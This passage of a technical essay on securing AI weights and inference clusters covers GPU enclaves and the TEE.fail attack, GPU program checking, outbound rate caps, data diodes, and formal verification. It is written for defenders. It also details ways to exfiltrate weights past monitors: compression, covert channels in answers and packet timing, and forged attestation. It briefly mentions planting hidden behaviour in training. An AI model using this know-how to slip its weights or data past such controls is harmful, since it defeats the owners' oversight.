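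*CloakLM* (2026) addresses another risk, that an attacker copies raw GPU memory. PyTorch and vLLM store weights in large contiguous blocks and read them in a predictable order, so the model is easy to reconstruct from a copy. CloakLM breaks up the blocks and shuffles the pieces. This could hinder an attacker who has only the raw bytes, but an attacker inside the serving engine could probably find the weights the same way the engine does.

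### Attacks with a screwdriver

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the trusted execution environments of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker puts a small device between a memory module and its socket and records all the data that passes between them. The equipment costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attacker also needs control of the server's operating-system kernel, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

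The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Suppose a program writes one value if a bit of a secret key is 0 and another if it is 1. An attacker can't read either value, but can see whether the encrypted bytes match ones recorded earlier, and so learn the key bit by bit.

The researchers extracted the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use these keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing as well, and run AI workloads without protection. An attacker with keys from one server could also forge a report for an unprotected machine, and a key service that accepts reports from any genuine processor could then send that machine the key to the weights. An owner can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from specific machines whose location and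 custody are known.

Neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix, according to SC Media. An outsider would struggle to get both physical access and control of the host, but a cloud provider's staff may have both, and confidential computing is supposed to keep them out too. Confidential computing is more useful in a guarded building that the model's owner controls, where the remaining threat is mostly a remote attacker who has taken over the host.

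### What the SL5 draft asks of the chip

Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard for Security Level 5 requires the accelerator itself to control access to its memory. Even a host with full privileges must not be able to override its decisions. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator has to cut off the host's access before decrypting it, and encrypt everything again before restoring access. It also has to reject any program without a valid signature, including the small programs for individual operations.

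Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory isolation and code checking on Blackwell depend on the processor's trusted execution environment, so an attack on the processor like TEE.fail also weakens the GPU's protection. Commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their threat models, while the draft requires tamper protection wherever the weights are in plaintext, including the compute cores.

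Chips also lack a defence against what the draft calls composition attacks, in which each operation is approved but the sequence leaks data. In the attack on GIFT described earlier, for example, someone requests single matrix multiplications until they can solve for the weights. One remedy, used in a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, is firmware that accepts only an approved sequence of operations. Another is to fuse many operations into one larger program and verify that it can't leak data, alone or in combination with others. Fusing operations fits well with the fix for the slowdown, since both give the GPU a large piece of work at once and the host fewer chances to interfere.

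These features take years to add to a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues, who want SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, urge AI companies to approach chip makers now. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) discusses a more radical proposal, a tamper-resistant "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all computation on them internally. It would run no general-purpose software and offer only a minimal interface for inference. That interface would be much easier to specify than PyTorch, but the module would still have to contain an AI accelerator.

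### Checking what the GPU may run

A GPU normally runs whatever program the server's software gives it. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) point out in *WarpGuard* that NVIDIA's runtime doesn't check whether the program it launches is the intended one. GPU memory also has no setting that separates code from data, so a GPU can execute bytes that a program has just written. CPUs have had such a setting for about two decades.

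Signing GPU programs prevents an attacker from loading a new one but not from misusing an approved one. Lindenmeier and colleagues give an example, based on an attack that other researchers demonstrated, in which a matrix program copies data into a fixed-size array on its stack. The number of copies depends on a parameter the attacker controls. If the parameter is too large, the program writes past the end of the array and overwrites the address it will return to, so it jumps to code the attacker chose even though its signature is still valid.

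Static validation looks for dangerous memory accesses before the program runs. Take a program that many GPU threads execute in parallel, each with its own number i from 0 to n − 1:

```
scale(x, out, n):
    out[i] = 2 * x[i]
```

A checker can work out that all the writes fall between out[0] and out[n − 1]. A single comparison at each launch can then confirm that this whole range belongs to the program's owner. This replaces n separate checks, possibly millions. If the program instead wrote to out[x[i]], the address would depend on the data, and the checker would have to reject the program or require a check while it runs.

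Honeycomb, which Mai and colleagues presented in 2023, is a software-based trusted execution environment that validates GPU programs when they load. Most of the overhead therefore comes before the computation starts. Honeycomb runs on AMD GPUs, whose instruction set AMD documents publicly. NVIDIA documents its own less fully, which makes a trustworthy checker harder to write for the chips that most AI clusters use.

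Honeycomb guarantees that a program reads and writes only where it is allowed to. A program that is allowed to read the weights and write to an output buffer can still copy the weights into that buffer. To prevent that, a system has to track where the data in each buffer came from.

GIFT, by Shi and colleagues, protects users' data with a monitor that records which user owns each segment of GPU memory and marks the weights as "parameters". Watching each GPU instruction can make GPU programs three times slower, so the team instead analyses each program in advance and writes a rule for how ownership passes from its inputs to its outputs. When vLLM asks to launch the program, the monitor applies the rule on the server's processor while the GPU runs at full speed.

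In the Alice and Bob attack, the hijacked vLLM gave Bob's request the location of Alice's cached conversation. Under GIFT, the rule for the attention program would identify the output as combining Alice's memory with Bob's, so the monitor would refuse. vLLM also can't get around this by mislabeling a prompt's owner. If it labels Alice's encrypted prompt as Bob's, the monitor tries Bob's key and decryption fails.

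The monitor is still unverified, but its central rule, that each byte of private data has one owner, is about as simple as the page-ownership rule that SeKVM's developers proved. A proof of the monitor would not be enough, because the flow rules also have to describe the GPU programs accurately. Shi and colleagues exclude side channels and denial of service from their guarantee. They also exclude the correctness of answers, because they assume users will notice seriously bad ones, so the guarantee would not cover a subtle change to the weights.

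WarpGuard records the path that each GPU program takes and compares it with the paths its code permits. It also checks that each place in the application launches only the programs it is supposed to. This lets it detect the stack attack above, which a signature would miss. Lindenmeier and colleagues tested it on a small NVIDIA board for robots. It reports violations to a separate verifier instead of blocking them itself. It also trusts the operating system, the GPU driver and CUDA, so it fits a robot with fixed software better than a shared AI server.

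### A slow exit

The weights of a large model are much bigger than the answers it produces, so an owner can limit outgoing data to an amount that lets the answers out but not the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker can't have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method.

Thiergart and colleagues build the SL5 network around this idea. Systems that need the weights sit in Weight Enclaves, separate networks inside the company's isolated network, and hardware limits the rate at which data can leave each enclave. Traffic inside an enclave is unrestricted, so GPUs can still exchange weights and gradients at full speed. The draft requires the limit to hold even if every other measure fails and nobody notices the attack.

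The rule a limiter has to enforce takes only a few lines:

```
once per second:
    budget = min(budget + RATE, MAX)

for each outgoing packet of n bytes:
    if n <= budget:
        budget = budget - n
        send the packet
    else:
        drop it
```

The budget is never more than MAX, and each second adds at most RATE. The device therefore sends at most MAX + RATE × t bytes over any t one-second updates, whatever the software inside the enclave does. This proof is about as short as the one for the grant example. A line that physically can't carry more than 800 kilobits a second would achieve the same with no logic to verify. The draft calls for organizations to run exfiltration tests on the cap, but not for a proof.

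The time needed to steal a model is then its size divided by the rate. One terabyte takes about 11.6 days at one megabyte per second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes per second.

That assumes the thief sends the weights as they are. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shows that a thief can compress them much further than an ordinary user would. An ordinary user needs the compressed model to work immediately, but a thief can repair the damage later with extra training. The table gives the resulting times for a one-terabyte model.

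| Rate out of the enclave | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB/s | 11.6 days | 17 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 100 KB/s | 116 days | 7.2 days | 28 hours |
| 10 KB/s | 3.2 years | 72 days | 11.6 days |

The evidence is much better for the middle column than for the last one. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 1.15 bits per weight, then repaired it by training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 1.6%. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the stolen weights. They call this 16-fold compression, although going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold.

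A model with 7 billion parameters did worse, scoring 48.5% on the same test at 1.52 bits per weight (guessing gives 25%), but its repair used only 50 million tokens. The figure of 100 or more rests partly on Llama-3-70B. The researchers compressed its weights to 0.1 bits each with little change, but did not show that a model of that size still works after such compression. I would base a cap on the 16-fold figure and leave a wide margin, because compression methods will probably improve.

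A longer theft is also easier to notice. If the defender has a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, a theft that takes 116 days succeeds with probability 0.99^116, or about 31%. Compressing the weights by a factor of 16 shortens the theft to 7.2 days and raises the chance of success to about 93%.

### Serving customers through the cap

A cap has to leave room for legitimate answers. English text takes about four bytes per token, so a cap of 100 kilobytes per second allows about 25,000 tokens per second, which is ample for a research team inside the company. But the earlier example of 500 replicas had 20,000 users online. If each receives 20 tokens per second, the answers take 1.6 megabytes per second, and a thief who used all of that capacity could steal a terabyte in about a week without compressing it.

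*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests ways to lower the cap. Text compresses much better than weights, so the enclave could send answers in compressed form. The strongest models could also be limited to answering short questions from a weaker model outside the enclave, which would write the text that the user sees. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, or releasing only high-level plans for weaker models to carry out. The SL5 network has no external connections, so the draft doesn't solve the problem for a public chatbot.

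A thief may also have to share the exit with real users. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender inspects all outgoing traffic, so the thief has to hide the weights in normal-looking answers to fake accounts. They estimate the time in days as

> T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

- M is the size of the model, and c is the fraction of it that remains after compression.
- E is how much data the service sends to one account per day.
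- N is the number of accounts the thief controls.
- s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

Suppose an attacker compresses a terabyte of stolen data 16 times and sends it out through 10,000 accounts, using one tenth of each answer. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes, the theft takes 5.7 years. If each also receives half an hour of speech a day, at four kilobytes per second, it takes under nine days. A service that produces audio or video therefore loses much of the protection that small answers give a text service.

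An owner can reduce s by checking that the answers match what the model would have produced. A model usually picks each word at random from several plausible ones, and an attacker who controls that choice can hide a few bits in it. If a known random seed determines the choice, a separate machine can repeat the calculation and detect a word that doesn't match. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proves a limit on how fast an attacker can send hidden data under such a scheme without being flagged. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the attacker must not be able to compromise the machine that repeats the calculation.

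An attacker can also leak data without sending any extra bytes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a gateway device on every wire out of a cluster, which would remove signals hidden in packet headers, timing and the electrical signal. An attacker who sent a thousand packets per second, each slightly early for a 0 or slightly late for a 1, would need about 250 years to steal a terabyte but only about a quarter of a second to steal a 256-bit key.

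### What fits through even a narrow exit

A cap on outgoing data does not protect encryption keys, because anyone who takes over a server in the enclave can send out the key to the weights almost at once. The cap still protects the weights if every copy that key can decrypt is inside the enclave, so owners should encrypt backups and other outside copies with different keys that no server in the enclave ever holds.

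Research ideas are small too. A description of a better training method may take a few pages, and a competitor could use it without the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a separate RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, covers how to protect this kind of knowledge.

Conversations are also small. If an average one takes 10 kilobytes, a cap of 100 kilobytes per second lets an attacker send out ten per second, or 864,000 a day. So user data needs to be protected before it reaches the exit, for example by GIFT's ownership rules or separate keys for each user.

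An attacker inside the enclave could sabotage a model without sending any data out, by changing some weights, inserting a hidden behaviour during training or deleting the saved copies. A trusted execution environment stops the host from tampering with the weights but doesn't stop a hijacked worker, and GIFT doesn't cover the correctness of answers. Of the measures described so far, separate storage that accepts new copies but never deletes old ones probably helps most, because the owner can at least return to an earlier version.

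The table compares the limits when an attacker already controls the serving engine.

| Limit | What has to be right | Has anyone verified it? | Weights | Users' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU trusted execution environment | Processor, GPU, firmware and all software inside | Outsiders can't check the GPU's firmware | Exposed | Exposed |
| Validation of GPU programs | The checker, its model of the GPU's instructions, and whatever enforces its decisions | No published proof | Exposed if an approved program can copy them out | Safe from programs of other owners, but exposed inside a shared engine |
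| GIFT | 5,600 lines of Rust, the flow rules, the hypervisor, the driver and the GPU | No | Harder to steal | Protected, except through side channels |
| Outbound cap | A rate limiter or a slow cable | Not required by the SL5 draft, but easy | Slow to steal | Exposed |

### A data center with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes an inference-only data center that combines several of these limits and is designed to protect trained models from the most capable states. The design splits the system into strict partitions, connects them with data diodes, and uses formally verified protocols for messages between partitions.

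A data diode is a network link that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a transmitter and no receiver. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) explains that a firewall isn't a substitute because an attacker who exploits a bug in the firewall can change its rules, but can't add the hardware a diode lacks. If no link leads out of a system, its secrets stay inside even when an attacker controls all of its software, including the kernel. A less trusted system also can't corrupt it without a link leading in, whether or not the kernel is correct.

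Inference needs data to flow both in and out, so a diode can't give the complete guarantee. A simple arrangement would use one partition to receive prompts, a second to hold the weights, and a third to send out answers, with a diode between each pair of neighbours. An attacker who hijacked the receiving partition could send malicious prompts onward but would get nothing back. An attacker who hijacked the sending partition could read answers but could not send commands to the machines with the weights. The remaining attack is to send a prompt that takes over the middle partition and makes it hide the weights in its answers. A bandwidth cap and a check on the answers would have to defend against this.

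Verified protocols make sense here because the messages between partitions can be simple. The code that reads prompts in the middle partition is directly exposed to attackers, and the pickle flaws in vLLM and SGLang were in code that does a similar job. A parser that accepts only a list of numbers of limited length has a short specification and could be small enough to prove correct. RAND also recommends formal methods for the other components that need high assurance, and removes every feature the building doesn't need rather than adding controls to a general-purpose cluster. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides on planning a data center that can withstand attacks by states, also concludes that such added controls have "limited upside".

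Working this way means giving up most of what makes a cloud convenient. RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as the main constraints, and recommends these data centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Comer and Young chose a system that tolerates delays and runs intermittently, with no networking, custom-built equipment, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. A company that updates its serving engine every week and answers millions of people in real time could not work this way.

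RAND says that operators could build such a facility today with proven technologies, but it recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the claim still needs testing. Fixed software would also make proofs easier to maintain. Engineers could verify the GPU programs once and use the result for as long as the model runs there, without the constant updates that GIFT's rules need.

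## Where would the next unit of effort buy the most security?

Most operators have a cluster already running and a limited budget to protect it, and few can rebuild their data center around one-way links. A proof about the hypervisor competes for that budget with simpler work, such as requiring logins, installing patches and switching off unused features. How much the proof helps depends on how else an attacker could get in, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows.

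### The cheapest route

Suppose an attacker wants the weights of a model that a company serves from a GPU cloud. The company's container shares a virtual machine with other customers' containers, and the physical server also runs other virtual machines. The attacker has several routes to the weights. Each route is a series of steps, and a rational attacker takes the route with the lowest total cost:

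> C = min over all routes r of (the sum of c(s) over the steps s in r)

- C is what the theft costs the attacker.
- c(s) is the cost of step s. An impossible step has an infinite cost.

One unit could be a week of a skilled attacker's time. All of these numbers are made up:

| Route | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open scheduler | Find the interface (0.5), submit a job that copies the weights (0.5) | 1 |
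| Framework flaw | Find the serving engine (1), exploit a flaw in it (3), copy the weights (1) | 5 |
| Container escape | Get a container in the same virtual machine (5), break out of it (14), copy the weights (1) | 20 |
| Hypervisor flaw | Get a virtual machine on the same server (5), break out of it (44), copy the weights (1) | 50 |
| Corrupt administrator | Bribe someone who can copy the weights (80) | 80 |

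Proving the hypervisor correct makes the step that takes an attacker 44 units of effort impossible, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. But while the scheduler is open, the theft is no harder, because the attacker can still carry it out with 1 unit of effort.

| Routes the operator has closed | Cost of the theft | Cost with a verified hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Scheduler | 5 | 5 |
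| Scheduler and framework | 20 | 20 |
| Scheduler, framework and container | 50 | 80 |

Once the operator has closed the three cheaper routes, the proof stops some attackers. Someone willing to spend 60 would steal the weights without the proof but give up with it. Someone willing to spend 100 would bribe the administrator either way, so the proof can add at most 30 to the cost of an attack until the operator also deals with administrators.

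Other defences have the same problem. Fixing every flaw in the framework also gains nothing while the scheduler accepts jobs from unauthorised users. The next unit of effort should go to closing the easiest route still open for attackers, whatever kind of work that takes.

### A neighbour with no cheap routes

The list of routes depends on who is attacking whom. For example, a tenant might have a virtual machine to itself, keep its scheduler on a private network, and let only its own staff use the serving engine. If the attacker is another customer on the same physical server, the hypervisor flaw and the corrupt administrator are the only two of the five routes left. The attacker's cost then rises from 50 to 80 as soon as the provider installs the verified hypervisor.

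A cloud provider therefore has a better reason to pay for the proof than any single tenant does. The provider can't make its customers patch their software, but one proof protects every customer who does. If 90 of 100 tenants are open to easy attacks, the proof helps only the other 10, who probably include the tenants with the most to lose.

The proof also improves security immediately in a sandbox pool whose operator has kept nearly everything valuable outside the sandboxes, as the HACMS engineers did on the helicopter.

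### What the calculation leaves out

Neither attackers nor defenders know exactly how much effort each route takes. An operator may also believe that the three easy routes are closed when someone has reopened the scheduler for a test. If each route has a 90% chance of being closed, independently of the others, all three are closed 0.9³ = 73% of the time, and the proof's average gain falls from 30 to about 22. This is a reason to check the easy routes again before starting a fix that takes much more effort.

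The calculation also leaves out detection. Suppose that discovery would cost a spy agency 200, because it would lose its access and its secret methods. If a job on the open scheduler has a 40% chance of discovery, that route costs the agency 1 + 0.4 × 200 = 81. A hypervisor exploit with a 5% chance of discovery costs 50 + 0.05 × 200 = 60. The agency would then prefer the hypervisor, so a proof helps even though the scheduler is still open. This may be one reason the public record, which consists mostly of noisy attacks, contains so few attacks on hypervisors.

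Many attackers want more than one victim. If 20 customers share the server, each in a separate virtual machine, attacking all of them through one hypervisor exploit takes 5 + 44 + 20 = 69 units of effort, or about 3.5 each. Attacking 20 different serving engines would take 100. But if all 20 customers run the same unpatched engine, the attacker needs only one exploit, and the total falls to 3 + (20 × 2) = 43. Like a shared hypervisor, popular software with a known flaw is attractive because one exploit works against many victims.

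### What a proof costs

The usual figures for seL4 are 20 person-years of work and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser corrects them in his blog post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. The 20 person-years include libraries that other projects can reuse, for example to reason about fixed-size numbers, and seL4 itself took 11. People wrote 165,000 of the lines, and tools generated the rest. The total has since passed a million lines because the team proved more.

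Researchers often compare projects by the number of lines of proof per line of code. seL4's figure is about 20 and SeKVM's is about 7, so verification appears to have become much cheaper. Heiser calls this ratio meaningless, and illustrates the point with a function that sorts a list of numbers. A specification could require the following:

1. The result is a list of whole numbers.
2. It has the same length as the input.
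3. Its numbers are in increasing order.
4. Every number in the result also occurs in the input.
5. Each number occurs as many times in the result as in the input.

A function that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the right length, satisfies the first three requirements. A function that also satisfies the fourth could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1], which only the fifth rules out. Each requirement makes the proof longer while the code stays the same, so a stronger guarantee takes more proof per line of code.

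The size of the specification is a better guide to the effort a proof takes. Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, 2.9 times as many as SeKVM's 1,700, so its proof should be about eight times as long. By Heiser's count it is 6.9 times as long, and by the SeKVM developers' own, larger count it is five times as long. So SeKVM's shorter proof mostly reflects a simpler specification. But CertiKOS, another verified kernel, fits the pattern poorly, with 95,000 lines of proof for only 1,400 lines of specification, and Heiser warns against reading too much into so few systems.

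If the square rule holds approximately, a component with a tenth of the specification needs about a hundredth as much proof. That favours small, separate checkers, such as the outbound rate limiter or the program that stops two tenants from sharing a server. Splitting a large system into k independent parts would divide the amount of proof by about k, not counting the work of proving that the parts fit together. Heiser doubts that this would help with seL4 itself, because nearly everything in the kernel depends on everything else.

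### Proofs that AI writes

All of these costs date from when people wrote the proofs. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an expert at the formal-methods company Galois, describes an early stage of the shift to AI-written proofs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed the expert as a "project manager".

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports a far bigger result. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All are in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes.

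The method turns a fuzz test into a theorem. A fuzz test is a small program that passes a block of bytes to a library. The theorem is that the program exits normally for every block below a certain size, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check the programmers wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the size limit as 64 megabytes. There are more than 2^500,000,000 such blocks, so fuzzing could never try them all.

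According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs total about 180 million lines, written for the proof assistant Rocq. That is over a thousand times as long as the handwritten part of seL4's original proof, though Heiser's warning about comparing proof sizes applies here too. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library that reads XML files.

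Nobody needs to read 180 million lines of proof, because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses of language models because the checker makes their mistakes harmless. People still have to read the theorem, which is short when it comes from a fuzz test.

The short theorem also limits what an AI cluster gains:

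- The proofs cover RISC-V machine code and a model of Linux, while GPU servers mostly use Intel, AMD or Arm processors. The bug fixes carry over to those processors, but the proofs don't.
- Each proof covers one test program. A serving engine that calls the same library in a different way is outside the theorem.
- A program can be insecure without crashing. The pickle flaws caused no crash, so a no-crash proof would not have ruled them out.

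Even so, some of the libraries that vLLM loads process images and other files from untrusted sources. Memory errors in this code can let an attacker into a server, and proofs of this kind can remove such errors.

Other groups are working on these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD processors. The proof covers everything the process does, including C standard library code, and doesn't depend on the compiler. The team used AI models but still needed experts to guide them.

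Some recent proofs also show that code meets its specification, not just that it doesn't crash. The Anthropic project proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code, which handles compressed data, follows its published standard. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to prove that production cryptographic code in Rust is correct. One set of tools translates the Rust into Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical specification, and two AI provers fill in the proofs. In 2024, the Cedar team found that such translation tools couldn't handle its Rust code. GIFT's monitor, also in Rust, now looks like a reasonable target, although its developers would first have to write down everything it should guarantee.

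### Flaws that AI finds

Attackers can use the same models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in April 2026 in which an Anthropic model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when users asked it to. On Linux, it wrote exploits that gave an ordinary program administrator rights, which an attacker in a container needs. On FreeBSD, it wrote one that gave someone with no account full control of a file server.

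The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated container and told copies of the model to look for a vulnerability, assigning each copy a different file. A second run of the model then checked whether any reported bug was real and important.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. It lets anyone crash a machine by sending it a malformed acknowledgement of network data. OpenBSD decides which of two sequence numbers comes first by subtracting them and looking at the sign. A toy version with 8-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 255 and then wrap around, shows the problem:

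- The kernel's list has one gap in the data, starting at byte 10, and the highest byte acknowledged so far is 20.
- The attacker claims to acknowledge data starting at 140.
- 140 − 10 = 130, which as a signed 8-bit number is −126. The kernel concludes that 140 comes before 10, and deletes the gap from its list.
- 20 − 140 = −120. The kernel concludes that 140 comes after 20, and tries to add a new gap to the end of the list, which is now empty.

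The kernel then writes through an invalid pointer, and the machine crashes. A human reviewer can easily assume that no number is both below 10 and above 20, but a proof of memory safety has to cover that case because the checker accepts only proofs that cover every value.

The search that found this flaw took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. If a verification expert costs $200,000 a year, the 11 person-years for seL4 come to $2.2 million, or about 110 times as much. The proof rules out whole classes of flaws, while the search finds only some of them. But an attacker needs only one flaw, and finding one became cheap before proving that software has none of a given class.

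Carlini and colleagues also describe a flaw in a virtual-machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. Such languages let programmers switch off the safety checks in code that deals directly with hardware, and the flaw was in code of this kind. It let a malicious guest write into the memory of a process on the host. The model could not turn this into a working break-out, though crashing the host would be easy. SeKVM treats the monitor as untrusted, so a guest that hijacked it still could not read another virtual machine's memory, but SeKVM's theorem does not rule out the crash.

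AI can search for memory errors easily because a crash confirms them. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own implicit rules without crashing, are harder to find. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest ones worked best. This result matters more to AI clusters than the work on memory errors, because flaws such as Ray's faulty browser check and SGLang's incomplete list of forbidden functions are logic bugs.

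Suppose AI makes exploiting a flaw ten times cheaper in the invented example above and leaves the cost of the other steps unchanged. The framework route falls from 5 to 2.3, the container escape from 20 to 7.4, and the hypervisor flaw from 50 to 10.4. The open scheduler still costs 1, and the administrator still costs 80. The routes stay in the same order, so the operator should still close the scheduler first. But the proof now raises the final cost from about 10 to 80, rather than from 50 to 80. A proof about the last boundary becomes more valuable when AI makes flaws cheaper to exploit, because the proof removes a step that AI would otherwise keep making cheaper.

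### Other uses of the same effort

Requiring a login by default would probably improve security the most for the effort. Ray's job interface, SGLang's weight transfer and the pickle messages from strangers were all dangerous because the software accepted requests from anyone who could connect. A developer can change a default once for everyone who installs the new version, while a proof about a hypervisor benefits only the clouds that run it. The drawback is that existing setups stop working until someone creates keys. Logins also don't protect against stolen credentials or malicious packages.

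Fast patching shortens the time an attacker has to use a published flaw. Suppose a serving engine has six serious flaws a year, never two at once. An operator who takes 30 days to install each patch runs with a known flaw for 180 days, while one who takes three days does so for 18. But patching can't help with flaws that only the attacker knows about, and there will be more of those as models get better at finding flaws.

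Heiser argued in 2022 that machine learning would favour attackers because it speeds up the search for flaws, while people still have to analyse, write, test and install the fixes. Models can now do some of that work. Claude wrote fixes for the bugs it found in the Theorem project, and Carlini and colleagues say that the improvements that help models exploit flaws also help them write patches. But patching still lagged in April, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found in the Mythos Preview tests, partly because human experts checked the most severe reports before sending them on. Carlini and colleagues still expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition.

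Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust removes most memory errors, which makes it a good option for firmware and drivers. It is less useful for the upper layers of an AI server. vLLM and SGLang are largely written in Python, which is already memory-safe, but that did not prevent the pickle flaws. GPU drivers are the most attractive target for a rewrite, but also one of the hardest, because they are large and have to manipulate memory directly.

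Operators can shrink the attack surface by removing features, closing ports and giving fewer programs access to the weights. They can start by switching off unused endpoints, as CERT/CC advised for SGLang. Splitting the serving engine so that the part that handles untrusted requests can't reach the weights takes longer, but it also makes later proofs easier because each part needs a shorter specification.

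| Measure | Stops | Doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Login by default | ShadowRay, strangers' requests for SGLang's weights | Stolen credentials, malicious packages |
| Fast patching | Attacks through Ray's browser flaw after its fix came out | Unknown flaws, Ray's open job interface (no version fixes it) |
| Memory-safe rewrite | Most memory errors in drivers and firmware | Pickle flaws, wrong settings |
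| Smaller attack surface | Attacks through features that the operator removes | Flaws in the features that remain |
| Verified hypervisor | Break-outs from one virtual machine to another | Anything inside one virtual machine |

The best next step therefore differs between operators. A company that trains on whole rented servers often has no hypervisor to verify, and gains more security from locking down its orchestrator, isolating the code that reads outside data, and capping outgoing traffic. A GPU cloud should first give each tenant a separate virtual machine and control plane, after which a verified hypervisor makes sense. The operator of a sandbox pool can justify one as soon as it has restricted what the sandboxes may connect to.

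### What advocates and sceptics expect from proofs

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) gave the best-known sceptical talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, but he is less opposed to verified hypervisors than the title suggests. He objects to three ambitions. The first is proving things about a model's weights, which he considers far too large for the tools. The second is proving that an AI system is safe in the world, which requires a model of the world that someone then has to justify. The third is building verified tools instead of general AI, which he expects to be uncompetitive, and unstable because a simple loop turns a tool into an agent. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular library for testing Python programs, and he wants formal verification to be one of several approaches. He says he is broadly a fan of using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats that as a substitute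 for other work on AI safety.

His point about the world model applies to hypervisors too, as Rowhammer shows. But the gap between the model and reality is much smaller for hypervisors than for the proposal he criticizes most sharply, from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their output safe for humans. Chip makers design processors to follow written rules, but biologists don't know all the rules of the human body.

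Omohundro, a computer scientist, answers such criticism by distinguishing between verifying existing software and designing new systems so that people can verify them. He wants infrastructure, including software, cryptography and hardware, that AI attackers provably can't break into. An untrusted AI could supply each design with its proof, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject it. He concedes that the transition will be dangerous, because older systems will stay vulnerable. Andrew Dickson, a critic of this programme, objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules, so proofs about the physical world are out of reach. Omohundro has been right so far that proofs about software would take little effort with AI. But Dickson's objection still applies to the parts of data-center security that involve buildings, people and tampered chips,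 because making proofs easier doesn't help when nobody can write the theorem.

Galois, which makes its money from formal methods, argues in *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on a race to patch the next flaw. That looks right for memory errors in stable code, but it is too hopeful for AI clusters as a whole, because many of their failures came from insecure settings and missing authentication.

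RAND's *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (June 2026) examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology also conceived and funded an experiment, which Galois' *High Voltage* describes. Galois and the company Math, Inc. will use AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of the Linux kernel that WireGuard uses to set up an encrypted connection between two machines. They would have to prove that the code follows the protocol and is memory-safe. This is a harder and more useful test than verifying a new program written for that purpose, because the code is already in use and its developers did not write it with a proof in mind.

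Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends using AI tools to verify widely used programs of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. It also recommends investing in measures that scale to larger programs sooner, but presents the first suggestion as lower-risk. Under the 200,000-line limit, the small core of a hypervisor is an easy candidate and PyTorch is far too large. vLLM is small enough, but its developers change it many times a day, and each change could break the proof.

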